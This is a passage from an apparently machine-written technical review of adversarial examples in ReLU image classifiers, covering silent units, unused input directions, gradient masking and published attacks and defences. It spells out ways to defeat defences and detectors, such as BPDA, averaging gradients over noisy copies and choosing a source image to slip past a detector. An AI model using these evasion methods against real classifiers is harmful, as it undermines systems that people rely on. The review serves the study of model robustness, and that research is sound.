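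The method starts from a source image, such as a goose, and changes it step by step towards a target image, such as a terrier. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss for "goose" changes fastest. At each step, the method removes the part of the change that lies along the gradient, so that the network's confidence in "goose" stays roughly constant, and adds a small correction in case the confidence drops. It stops if the confidence falls too far below its value for the source image.

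The researchers took about 1,000 ImageNet pictures and moved each towards five pictures from other classes. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by only 0.008 on average (root mean square, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), but the network still assigned them to the source class with high confidence. Each final image is therefore its target plus an ordinary small perturbation. The new finding is that confidence in the source class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source to the final image. Lines of high confidence thus run from one picture towards pictures of many other classes, like the arms of a star. The researchers infer that training a network to separate particular pairs of classes would not remove these lines, because there are too many.

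By contrast, the confidence dropped to almost zero on a straight line between an image made with a standard adversarial attack and a real image of the class it imitated. Vrabel and colleagues used a similar pattern to detect attacks. They measured the highest loss on the line between two images with the same predicted class, and the median was 1.79 for two real images but 5.99 when one of them was adversarial. On CIFAR-10, their detector was 93.7% accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method based on optimization, but only 69.8% accurate against a simple one-step attack. The detector compares each image with a reference picture from the predicted class. An attacker might evade it by using that reference picture as the source for the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, since the loss would not peak on the line between the source and the resulting image. The detection experiments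 did not include this case.

### Architecture or training objective

Li, Zhang and Malik attribute collisions to the architecture. They argue that more training data can change the weights and the size of the polytopes but generally can't remove the collisions, because any ReLU layer with fewer active units than inputs has them. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the harmful cases to the cross-entropy loss. Their invertible network failed in the same way even though its hidden layers have no collisions.

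These claims concern different questions, because the architecture determines whether collisions exist, while training affects which differences between inputs leave the output unchanged. A network with continuous activation functions that reduces 784 numbers to ten scores must have collisions, whether or not it uses ReLU. The loss proposed by Jacobsen and colleagues left the number of ignored values unchanged but made those values far less informative about the class. Li, Zhang and Malik also suggest a training penalty that would make the polytopes smaller, so they allow that training could help.

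There is only weak evidence that ReLU in particular is responsible. The MNIST network would have missed 528 dimensions with any activation function. The layer tested in VGG-16 also loses most of its input dimensions because it has only 4,096 units for 25,088 inputs. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found long paths of constant confidence in DeiT-S, an image transformer that uses GELU instead of ReLU.

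Vrabel and colleagues add a reason to doubt that cross-entropy creates the connections between inputs with the same prediction. They found such connections in networks with random weights, before any training, and conjecture that this is a general feature of high-dimensional spaces, though they give only a proof sketch. In trained networks the connecting paths were nearly straight, so training seems to affect their shape. The connections aren't necessarily harmful, since two pictures of the same fruit should get the same prediction.

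The training data also matter. In the test with the extra pixel, that pixel alone identified the class of every training image, so the network could classify them without learning the shapes of the digits. Changing the loss helped, but including images without the pixel would have removed the shortcut directly.

### Resisting small changes and noticing real ones

Tramèr and colleagues show that adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, can make invariance attacks easier. This training teaches a network to keep its prediction when an attacker changes the input by at most some distance ε.

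Suppose a network keeps its prediction for an image x under every change up to size ε, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the image's true class. If ε is larger than ε*, the network keeps its prediction even after some changes that alter the true class. If ε is smaller than ε*, the network may still react to larger changes that leave the true class the same. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this. Constructing one is as hard as the original classification task, however, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

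To test this on MNIST, the researchers took a digit and looked for the nearest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then moved the digit towards that image, either by changing as few pixels as possible or by changing every pixel by at most ε, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. They also edited some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

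Changing a few pixels worked for 55 of 100 images, with about 26 pixels changed on average. The automated method with ε = 0.4 worked for 37 of 100, and editing by hand within the same limit worked for 88% of images. The next table shows how often three networks predicted the new human label on images where that label had changed. All three networks were 99% accurate on unmodified digits.

| Change to the image | No defence | Binary-ABS | Adversarial training, ε = 0.3 |
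|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

Binary-ABS is another defended classifier. The percentages come from only a few images, especially at ε = 0.3, where only 21 of 100 automated attempts met the 70% threshold. The pattern also appeared, though, when the researchers trained a series of networks with increasing ε. Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often, and even those trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

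A mathematical proof of robustness did not prevent the problem. One defended network was proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test images under any change up to ε = 0.4, even if the change turned the image into a different digit. On the 100 automated examples, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. A network that never changed its prediction would match the human label about as often, since people saw a new digit in roughly a third of the images. On the hand-edited examples, the defended network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

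Such a network can still do well on the normal test set because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, which makes some crude features unusually reliable. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 even after large changes to individual pixels. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the defended networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

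Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist large changes. On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared normal networks with ones trained to resist changes of at most 4/255 per pixel. They measured the average confidence for the source class across triangles whose corners were a source image and two of the final images from their method.

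| Network | Confidence on the source image | Average confidence in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 much less responsive inside the triangles, which extend far beyond the small changes it had trained on. It had no such effect on DeiT-S, whose confidence in the triangle was about 80% of its confidence on the source image with or without adversarial training. The final images for the adversarially trained networks were further from their targets, and those for DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source.

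Adversarial training may even make collisions in the internal activations rarer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which different-looking images with nearly the same logits were harder to find for robust networks than for normal ones. The two results are compatible, because a network can produce different logits for two images and still predict the same class.

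## Inputs that activate silent units and change the prediction

To change a prediction with an ordinary perturbation, an attacker has to move the input out of its collision set. Activating a silent unit is one way to do this.

### The flip in the example network

The three-unit network gives the input (0.9, 0.1) a score of 0.4 and predicts class A. If the attacker raises x2 to 0.7, h2 becomes 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Its outgoing weight is −4, so the new score is

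0.9 − 4 · 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4

and the prediction is class B. With x1 fixed at 0.9 and x2 above 0.5, the score is 0.4 − 4 · (x2 − 0.5). It reaches zero at x2 = 0.6, where the prediction flips.

| x2 | h2 | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | B |

Between 0.5 and 0.6, h2 is active but too weak to change the predicted class. The change to B is an error only if the true class is still A. In the earlier scenario where a reading above 0.3 signals a fault, B is correct, so activating h2 corrects the prediction.

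### The condition for a flip

Suppose a silent unit has incoming weights w and a pre-activation of −a on the original input. Its outgoing weight v has the sign that pushes the score towards the other class, and the margin is the distance between the score and the decision threshold. If the attacker changes the input by r and nothing else in the network responds, the prediction flips when the new activation times its outgoing effect covers the margin:

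|v| · (w · r − a) ≥ margin

If the change can have a length of at most ε, the attacker gets the largest w · r by moving along w, which gives ε‖w‖. The unit can therefore flip the prediction only if

ε ≥ (a + margin/|v|) / ‖w‖

For h2 at (0.9, 0.1), this is 0.4 + 0.4/4 = 0.5, the distance from x2 = 0.1 to x2 = 0.6. If the limit applies to each input separately, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖. A silent unit is easiest to exploit when it is barely off, its weights are large and the prediction is close to the threshold.

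Even then, flipping the prediction through an active unit may take a smaller input change. From (0.9, 0.1), lowering x1 by 0.4 flips the prediction through h1, while flipping it through h2 takes a change of 0.5. From (0.9, 0.2), flipping it through either unit alone takes a change of 0.4. The smallest change uses both units, lowering x1 to about 0.81 and raising x2 to about 0.58, a distance of 0.39.

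In a deeper network, |v| stands for the activation's effect on the final score after the later layers, which may mask that effect. The effects of activating several silent units can also add up. A hundred units that each contribute 0.01 close a margin of 1, though opposite effects cancel.

Fitting the training examples does not keep the effect of activating a silent unit small. If a unit outputs zero on every training example, an outgoing weight of −4 does not change the loss on any of them.

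### Input directions that training never uses

Active units can have unchecked weights too. For a unit in the first layer, the gradient from a training example x_j is g · r′(z) · x_j, which is a multiple of the input itself. Gradient descent adds up steps of this kind, so after training the unit's weight vector is

w(end) = w(start) − Σ c_j · x_j

where c_j collects the learning rates and upstream gradients for example j. Now take a direction q that is at right angles to every training input, so that q · x_j = 0 for all j. Every term in the sum drops out:

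q · w(end) = q · w(start)

Along q, the weights keep their random starting values however long training lasts. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only adds earlier gradients again. Adam can, because it rescales each weight's step separately, so the update may no longer be a combination of training inputs.

The simplest case is a pixel that is black in every training image. Its value is always zero, so its weight never receives a gradient. If that weight started at 0.3, it is still 0.3 after training, and turning the pixel white raises the unit's pre-activation by 0.3. An unused direction can also involve several inputs. If x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, no example has a component along (1, −1), and the difference between their weights keeps its starting value.

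A silent unit has no effect until the input crosses a threshold, whereas a step along an unused direction immediately changes the pre-activations of active units. Tests on normal data miss both because that data doesn't activate the unit or vary along the direction.

### How leftover weights make a network vulnerable

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that these leftover weights can let a small perturbation flip the prediction. They consider a network with d inputs and n hidden ReLU units:

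N(x) = Σ v_i · ReLU(w_i · x)

The sign of N(x) determines the class. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights, which start with variance 1/d. Each output weight is fixed at 1/√n or −1/√n. All the data lie in a linear subspace, which leaves ℓ of the d input directions unused.

Their first result is about the slope of the output along the unused directions at a data point. Only the k units that are active there contribute. Each one adds its leftover weights, which have ℓ components of variance 1/d, multiplied by 1/√n or −1/√n. The sum of k such random vectors has a squared length of about kℓ/(nd). The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), that the slope is at least

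√(kℓ / (2nd))

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35. More training examples don't reduce it if they lie in the same subspace.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee that a step will change the prediction, because units may switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a direction for inputs with a positive output by adding up the leftover weights of all units with negative output weights and subtracting those of all units with positive ones. Moving in this direction changes each unit's pre-activation by about ℓ/d through the unit's own leftover weights, and by only about √(ℓn)/d through chance overlaps with the other units' leftover weights. If ℓ is much larger than n, the step raises the pre-activations of units with negative output weights and does not raise those of units with positive ones, so the output falls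 until its sign changes. The same direction works for every input in the subspace with a positive output, and the opposite direction works for every input with a negative one.

The required length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (n/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active units that oppose the prediction. For the training points closest to the threshold, Melamed and colleagues estimate that |N(x)| grows no faster than about log²(d), because the training gradients become tiny beyond that. The length of an image grows like √d, so the perturbation becomes relatively small as the number of inputs increases.

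The guarantee is of little use at ordinary sizes. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(n − 1) · log(n²d), which no network with 784 inputs and more than three hidden units can satisfy. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also large. If half the directions are unused and a quarter of the units are active and oppose the prediction, the bound is 64 times the output. An input with 784 values of about 1 has a length of about 28, so the bound exceeds that length unless the output is below 0.44.

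The proof also relies entirely on units that are already active. Silent units may activate along the way and contribute to the change in prediction, but they aren't necessary for it.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope along the unused directions is at most β√(2kℓ/n), where β is the standard deviation of the starting weights. With 784 inputs, β is usually about 0.036, and lowering it to 0.0009 guarantees a slope of at most 1/28.

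Weight decay has a similar effect. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Gradient updates offset this shrinkage for the weights that the network uses, but not for the leftover weights, which after T steps are (1 − ηλ)^T times their starting size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they are at 61% of that size after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. Weight decay therefore gives more protection when training lasts longer.

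The same reasoning applies to dead units. If weight decay halves all three parameters of h2, the unit becomes max(0, 0.5·x2 − 0.25) with an outgoing weight of −2. It still switches on at x2 = 0.5, but the prediction for x1 = 0.9 now flips at x2 = 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies, smaller starting weights and weight decay, on tiny datasets, with 7 points on a line in a plane and 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. After default training, the decision boundary passed close to the data in the unused direction. Either remedy moved it much further away.

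They then trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 input dimensions, one of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and one of MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. For 200 points, they measured how large a perturbation a standard attack needed to change the prediction. Reducing the starting weights of the first layer increased the required size when the attack could move in any direction or only in directions the data didn't use. It had almost no effect when the attack had to stay within the data's subspace.

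Real images vary at least slightly in every direction. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variation, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. The other directions account for the remaining 5%, so training does adjust the weights there, though perhaps only slightly. The MNIST experiment avoided this complication by removing the remaining variation from the data.

### Quiet channels in image classifiers

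In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) looked for unusual activity in the 512 channels of the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, an image model, trained on CIFAR-10. A channel is a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. They averaged each channel's activation over all positions and counted the channel as active if its average exceeded 1% of the highest value among the channels.

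Researchers attacked the test images of one class with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image in small steps that increase the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The altered images often activated channels that the original images rarely activated, and activated the usual channels less often. The pattern held for other classes and for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In a ResNet-152 tested on 5,900 ImageNet dog pictures, the altered images also activated the channels more evenly than the originals did.

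Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *CIFS* that attacks on a normally trained ResNet-18 tend to amplify the channels whose weights count against the correct class.

These results fit the idea that attacks exploit quiet parts of a network, but they are weak evidence that attacks use silent units. Bai and colleagues compared images within one class. *Topological Neural Collapse* found that many units are off for some classes and on for others, so a channel that is quiet for airplanes may be active for birds. If an attack makes the network classify an airplane as a bird, "bird" channels should become active. In this ResNet-18, the prediction is a weighted sum of the 512 channels, so an attack can't change it without changing the channels. To show that attacks use silent units, the experiment would have to find channels that stay off for natural images of every class.

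### A defence that suppresses quiet channels

Bai and colleagues used their observation to design a defence, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS). A small extra classifier learns how important each channel is to each class, and the network multiplies its channels by these weights. The network uses the weights for the true class during training, and those for the class the extra classifier predicts afterwards. CAS works alongside adversarial training.

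The reported gains shrank under stronger tests. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, CAS raised accuracy against a Carlini–Wagner attack from 50.90% to 67.17%. The same network scored 65.21% against a simple one-step attack, which should have been less damaging. This suggests that the Carlini–Wagner attack failed to find perturbations that would have changed the prediction. Bai and colleagues report that accuracy against AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of four attacks, rose only from 47.46% to 48.38%.

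In their main tests, Bai and colleagues attacked the extra classifier and the network's final output together, with the same balance between the two as in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the balance. They tried seven balances and kept the most harmful one. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at the end of training. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

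| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With CAS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps (Bai and colleagues) | 46.50% | 48.88% |
| AutoAttack (Bai and colleagues) | 41.90% | 44.74% |
| PGD, 100 steps, most harmful division (Yan and colleagues) | 44.72% | 43.22% |

In Yan and colleagues' tests, CAS usually helped, but it failed when the attack targeted only the extra classifier. On SVHN it also did worse than adversarial training alone, at 43.75% compared with 45.81%. The successful attack is evidence against CAS even though Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

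Yan and colleagues' own method, CIFS, also rescales channels, but it uses the two most likely classes instead of one. It scored 48.70% in the same CIFAR-10 test. A version that almost switches off the channels counting against those classes raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 46.64% to 49.87%. Controlling channels may therefore help somewhat, but these figures come from the method's designers, who acknowledge that they can't fully explain why it helps.

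### Explanations that do not need silent units

A small change to the input can reverse the sign of even a linear function if it has many inputs. Let f(x) = w · x, where w points in a random direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, w and x are nearly at right angles, so |f(x)| is typically about ‖w‖ · ‖x‖/√d. The shortest change to x that reverses the sign has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. This is 3.6% of the length of x for 784 inputs, and 0.26% for the 150,528 inputs of a standard ImageNet picture.

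Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that the same happens in ReLU networks with random weights. Units switch on and off as the input moves, but within a fairly large ball around the original input, this changes the gradient by only a small fraction of its size. The network is therefore almost linear there, and a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. The required step is again proportional to ‖x‖/√d, with a constant that grows with depth. The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth without very narrow layers. Very deep random networks compute nearly constant functions, so they have no such adversarial examples.

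According to Melamed and colleagues, Montanari and Wu (2022) prove a similar result with weaker assumptions about the width and the activation function. If the effect doesn't depend on ReLU, it can't be caused by units being exactly silent.

These theorems describe untrained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. The work on unused directions partly answers this question, because a trained network's first-layer weights are still random along those directions.

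Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one changes the readings of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) study superposition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

A small example shows how this can flip a prediction. Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The true class is the one with the most evidence, and the network scores each class by how far the combined vector extends along that class's direction.

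| Evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Combined vector | Scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 | (1, 0.8) | 1, 0.8, 0.04 | Class 1 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.2 | (0.88, 0.96) | 0.88, 0.96, 0.24 | Class 2 |

The attacker adds a little evidence for class 3, which lowers the score for class 1 and raises the score for class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the new prediction is wrong.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task. Their main version is entirely linear, so it has no units that could fall silent, yet attacks still succeed. The attacks had a cosine similarity with the direction their theory predicts of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This close match is not very surprising, because the attack follows the gradient, which in a linear network is a combination of exactly these directions. More informatively,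 attacks transferred between models 98% of the time, instead of 5%, when the models arranged their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted pattern in image transformers, mostly ones with an added narrow layer.

They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. They also find that weight decay alone can compress a network's features into fewer dimensions, which encourages superposition. Weight decay may therefore reduce vulnerability along unused directions while increasing it elsewhere.

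### How much silent units explain

Silent units probably explain only a small part of ordinary adversarial vulnerability. Some of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled had no hidden units, and the theorems for ReLU networks rely on active units to change the prediction. Standard attacks also follow the gradient, and a silent ReLU unit contributes nothing to the gradient until it switches on. The high success rates of these attacks suggest that most changes in prediction at least begin with active units.

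Some evidence suggests that switching matters, though. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) count how many units switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each data point. Late in training, this number falls and networks become more robust. The researchers attribute the fall to massive activations, which are a few values far larger than the rest. One huge input to a layer can push most pre-activations far from zero, so small changes no longer switch the units.

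Setting the four largest activations in a small image transformer to zero raised the number of units that switch on or off at nearby inputs from 48 to 62. The share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. But zeroing the largest ones also lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs from 71.9% to 59.4%, so general damage to the network may explain some of the change. The count includes every unit that switches at nearby inputs, and most of these may be ordinary units that also switch between normal inputs.

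A more direct test would be to remove every unit that is silent on all the training data and then repeat the attack. Removing these units wouldn't change any prediction on the training data, so a drop in the attack's success would measure how much they had contributed. None of the studies described here ran this test.

### Why random noise seldom finds a flip

Random testing would quickly find the flip in the three-unit network. With x1 at 0.9 and x2 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, 40% of the samples cross the threshold. This speed depends on the network having only two inputs.

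Suppose instead that a silent unit has 784 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and that flipping the prediction requires raising the unit's pre-activation by 39.2. An attacker can do this by raising every input by 0.05. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each input by 0.05 typically moves the pre-activation by only 1.4, because most of the changes cancel. The noise raises it by 39.2 only if all 784 changes are upwards, which has probability 2^−784. In general, for a unit with d inputs, an attacker who knows the right direction can move the pre-activation about √d times as far as random noise of the same length does. The attacker has the same advantage when flipping the prediction through active units.

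In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in trained networks. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes and attacked the test images. For every image whose prediction the attack could change, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to a chosen multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. The table gives medians over pairs of classes.

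| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the attack could flip | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
| Of these, flipped by noise up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Of these, flipped by noise up to 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| Of these, flipped by noise up to 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

On ImageNet, the attack could change the predicted class of 94.2% of images for a ResNet-50, but noise up to ten times as long changed the class of only 2.5% of those images. An image counts toward the noise figure if any of the 2,000 noise samples changed its class, so the chance per sample is even lower.

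Sutton and colleagues prove that if the decision boundary near an input is flat, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. Real boundaries are more complicated. If they were flat, 2,000 samples of the largest noise would together have only about a 1 in 35,000 chance of changing the prediction for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. In the experiment, they changed it for about 40% of the images. For Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation predicts a change for nearly every image, but the prediction changed for only 57%.

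Adding random noise to training images is also a poor defence. When Sutton and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, even large amounts of noise did not make the networks significantly harder to attack, but did make them much less accurate.

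## Why a search by gradients can miss these changes

Most attacks look for a perturbation by following the gradient of the score or the loss with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exact within the current linear region but can be wrong outside it.

### A zero gradient in the example network

Near (0.9, 0.1) the score is x1 − 0.5, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the attacker controls only x2, a gradient attack has no direction to follow and returns the original input. But raising x2 to 0.6 or more changes the prediction to class B.

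While h2 is off, the slope of its ReLU is zero, so the gradient through h2 is zero despite its outgoing weight of −4. The gradient therefore contains no information about how close h2 is to switching on or how the output would change if it did.

A gradient search can miss a flip even when the attacker controls both inputs. Suppose the attacker starts from (0.9, 0.2) and can change each input by at most 0.35. Following the gradient leads to (0.55, 0.2), where the score is 0.05 and the prediction is still class A. But the attacker could also reach (0.55, 0.55), where h2 is 0.05, so the score is 0.55 − 4 · 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.15 and the prediction is class B. The same happens for any limit from 0.32 to just under 0.4.

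Random starting points help in this case. If the attack starts at a random permitted point within the limit of 0.35, x2 is above 0.5 about 9% of the time. The gradient for x2 is then −4, and the attack finds the change that flips the prediction. Twenty random starts include at least one such point about 85% of the time. With hundreds of inputs, the chance of starting at such a point can be far smaller, because random noise seldom moves a pre-activation far.

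Anyone can confirm that a network is vulnerable by checking the input from a successful attack, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular settings, found nothing.

### Gradient masking

Researchers learned this from a series of failed defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of useful gradients without necessarily removing the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

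Some of these defences used operations without a usable derivative. Others added randomness, which made a single gradient misleading, or used such long chains of computation that gradients vanished or exploded. Adversarial training did not rely on masking gradients, and Athalye and colleagues reported that its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 47%.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get past operations without a usable derivative. The attacker runs the network normally to compute its output, but replaces each such operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth. The slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere, but over larger changes the rounded value rises about as much as the original, so the attacker can use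 a slope of 1 instead.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients works better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

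The attack on x2 alone shows the last three of these signs. It fails at any limit, while 40% of random values of x2 flip the prediction. But a network can pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

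### A dispute about saturated networks

An exchange from 2017 shows how easily researchers can mistake a broken gradient for robustness. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to operate mostly on the flat parts of their activation functions, an idea they took from the switch-like responses in the branches of biological neurons. For ReLU units, their training penalty was max(0, z), which is lowest when a unit is off.

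Nayebi and Ganguli tested saturated networks on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction of its gradient's sign. With a change of 0.25 per pixel, a saturated sigmoid network was still 94.43% accurate, compared with 0% for a normal network and 81.71% for an adversarially trained one. Iterative attacks often failed too, and one had still not turned a 3 into a 7 after 30 million steps. Nayebi and Ganguli observed that the input could change a lot while the output hardly changed, and argued that this flatness probably protected the network.

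Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a different explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own versions of the networks and found that over 98% of the gradient values in the saturated sigmoid network were exactly zero. The rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a normal network. For 97.9% of the images, every gradient value was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

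Rounding can make a computed gradient zero when the true gradient is not. At z = 40, the true slope of the sigmoid is about 4 × 10^−18, but a computer rounds the sigmoid's value to exactly 1, so it calculates the slope as 1 · (1 − 1) = 0. Dividing z by 10 before applying the sigmoid gives an activation of 0.982, still close to 1, and a slope of about 0.0018 with respect to the original z. Brendel and Bethge used this kind of rescaling to compute the gradient, then tested the resulting image on the original saturated network.

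| Saturated network | Accuracy on normal images | With standard FGSM | With FGSM and rescaled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Scaling down the final layer fixed the gradients in the ReLU network, because the conversion of scores into probabilities had saturated there. The silent hidden units stayed silent during this calculation, so the result is not evidence that they had kept the gradient search from finding the prediction changes.

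Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and did not repeat the longer attacks. They concluded only that Nayebi and Ganguli had yet to rule out numerical error as the source of the robustness. The evidence is stronger for Brendel and Bethge's own versions of the networks, because a single successful step shows that a network is vulnerable.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Later defenders disrupted gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the paper's most robust networks, k was a tenth of the layer's size, so about 90% of the units output zero for any given input.

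Suppose a layer has two units with values of 1.00 and 0.99 and outgoing weights of 5 and −5, and k is 1. Only the first unit passes on its value, so the output is 5. If a tiny change in the input raises the second value to 1.01, only the second unit passes on its value, and the output jumps to −5.05. The gradient before the jump depends only on the first unit, so it can't be used to predict the jump.

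Xiao and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, a normally trained ResNet-18 with the defence had 13.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for the ReLU version. Adversarial training raised these figures to 50.7% and 43.6%, respectively. They doubted that BPDA could defeat the defence, because the errors of any smooth replacement would build up from layer to layer.

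In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced the accuracy of these two networks to 0% and 0.16%. They had noticed that the loss stays roughly constant over a small area and then jumps. A gradient describes the loss only in the area where it was computed, so they averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This takes about two million gradient calculations per image, whereas Xiao and colleagues had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps.

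Averaging can also reveal a silent ReLU unit, but only if the noise is large enough to switch the unit on. At (0.9, 0.1), adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to x2 takes it above the unit's threshold of 0.5 about 9% of the time. The gradient for x2 is −4 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so the average is about −0.36, which correctly indicates that the attacker should raise x2. With a standard deviation of 0.05, practically no sample crosses the threshold and the average stays at zero.

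Xiao and colleagues had checked for one of the warning signs by running a transfer attack, which does not use the defended network's gradients. It creates adversarial examples on another network and then tries them on the defended one. This attack did worse than the gradient attacks, which seemed reassuring, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks are often weak and that attacks which query the defended network directly would have been a better test.

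### Changing the slope of inactive units

Attackers can apply the idea behind BPDA to ReLU. In the example, using a slope of 1 for h2 while it is off changes the gradient for x2 from 0 to −4. The attack then raises x2, and the real score starts to fall once x2 passes 0.5.

Doing this for every inactive unit would distort the gradient, because most of them will stay off. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore change the slope for only a few. They consider inactive units whose activation would help the attack, and rank them by

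c · z + g

where z is the pre-activation, g is the gradient arriving from the next layer and c is a constant, usually 1. The attack tries to lower the score, so for h2 the value of g is 4 and the rank is −0.4 + 4 = 3.6. A unit with the same g but a pre-activation of −3 would get only 1. In most tests, they set the slope to 1 for the top 1% of candidates. They also set it to 0 for some active units that the attack would soon switch off.

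The gains were modest. Liu and colleagues added their method to five attacks and tested each on five ImageNet networks. With FGSM, the average perturbation was up to 18.7% smaller. With the four iterative attacks, most of the reductions were between 1% and 8%, and in two cases the Carlini–Wagner attack needed slightly larger perturbations with the method than without it. The method adds a ranking of units to each gradient calculation, but they give no run times.

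### Optimizing over activation patterns

*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) gives each unit an adjustable switch with a value between 0 and 1. The search changes the input and the switches together, so it can estimate whether turning a unit on would help the attack, even if the current input leaves that unit off.

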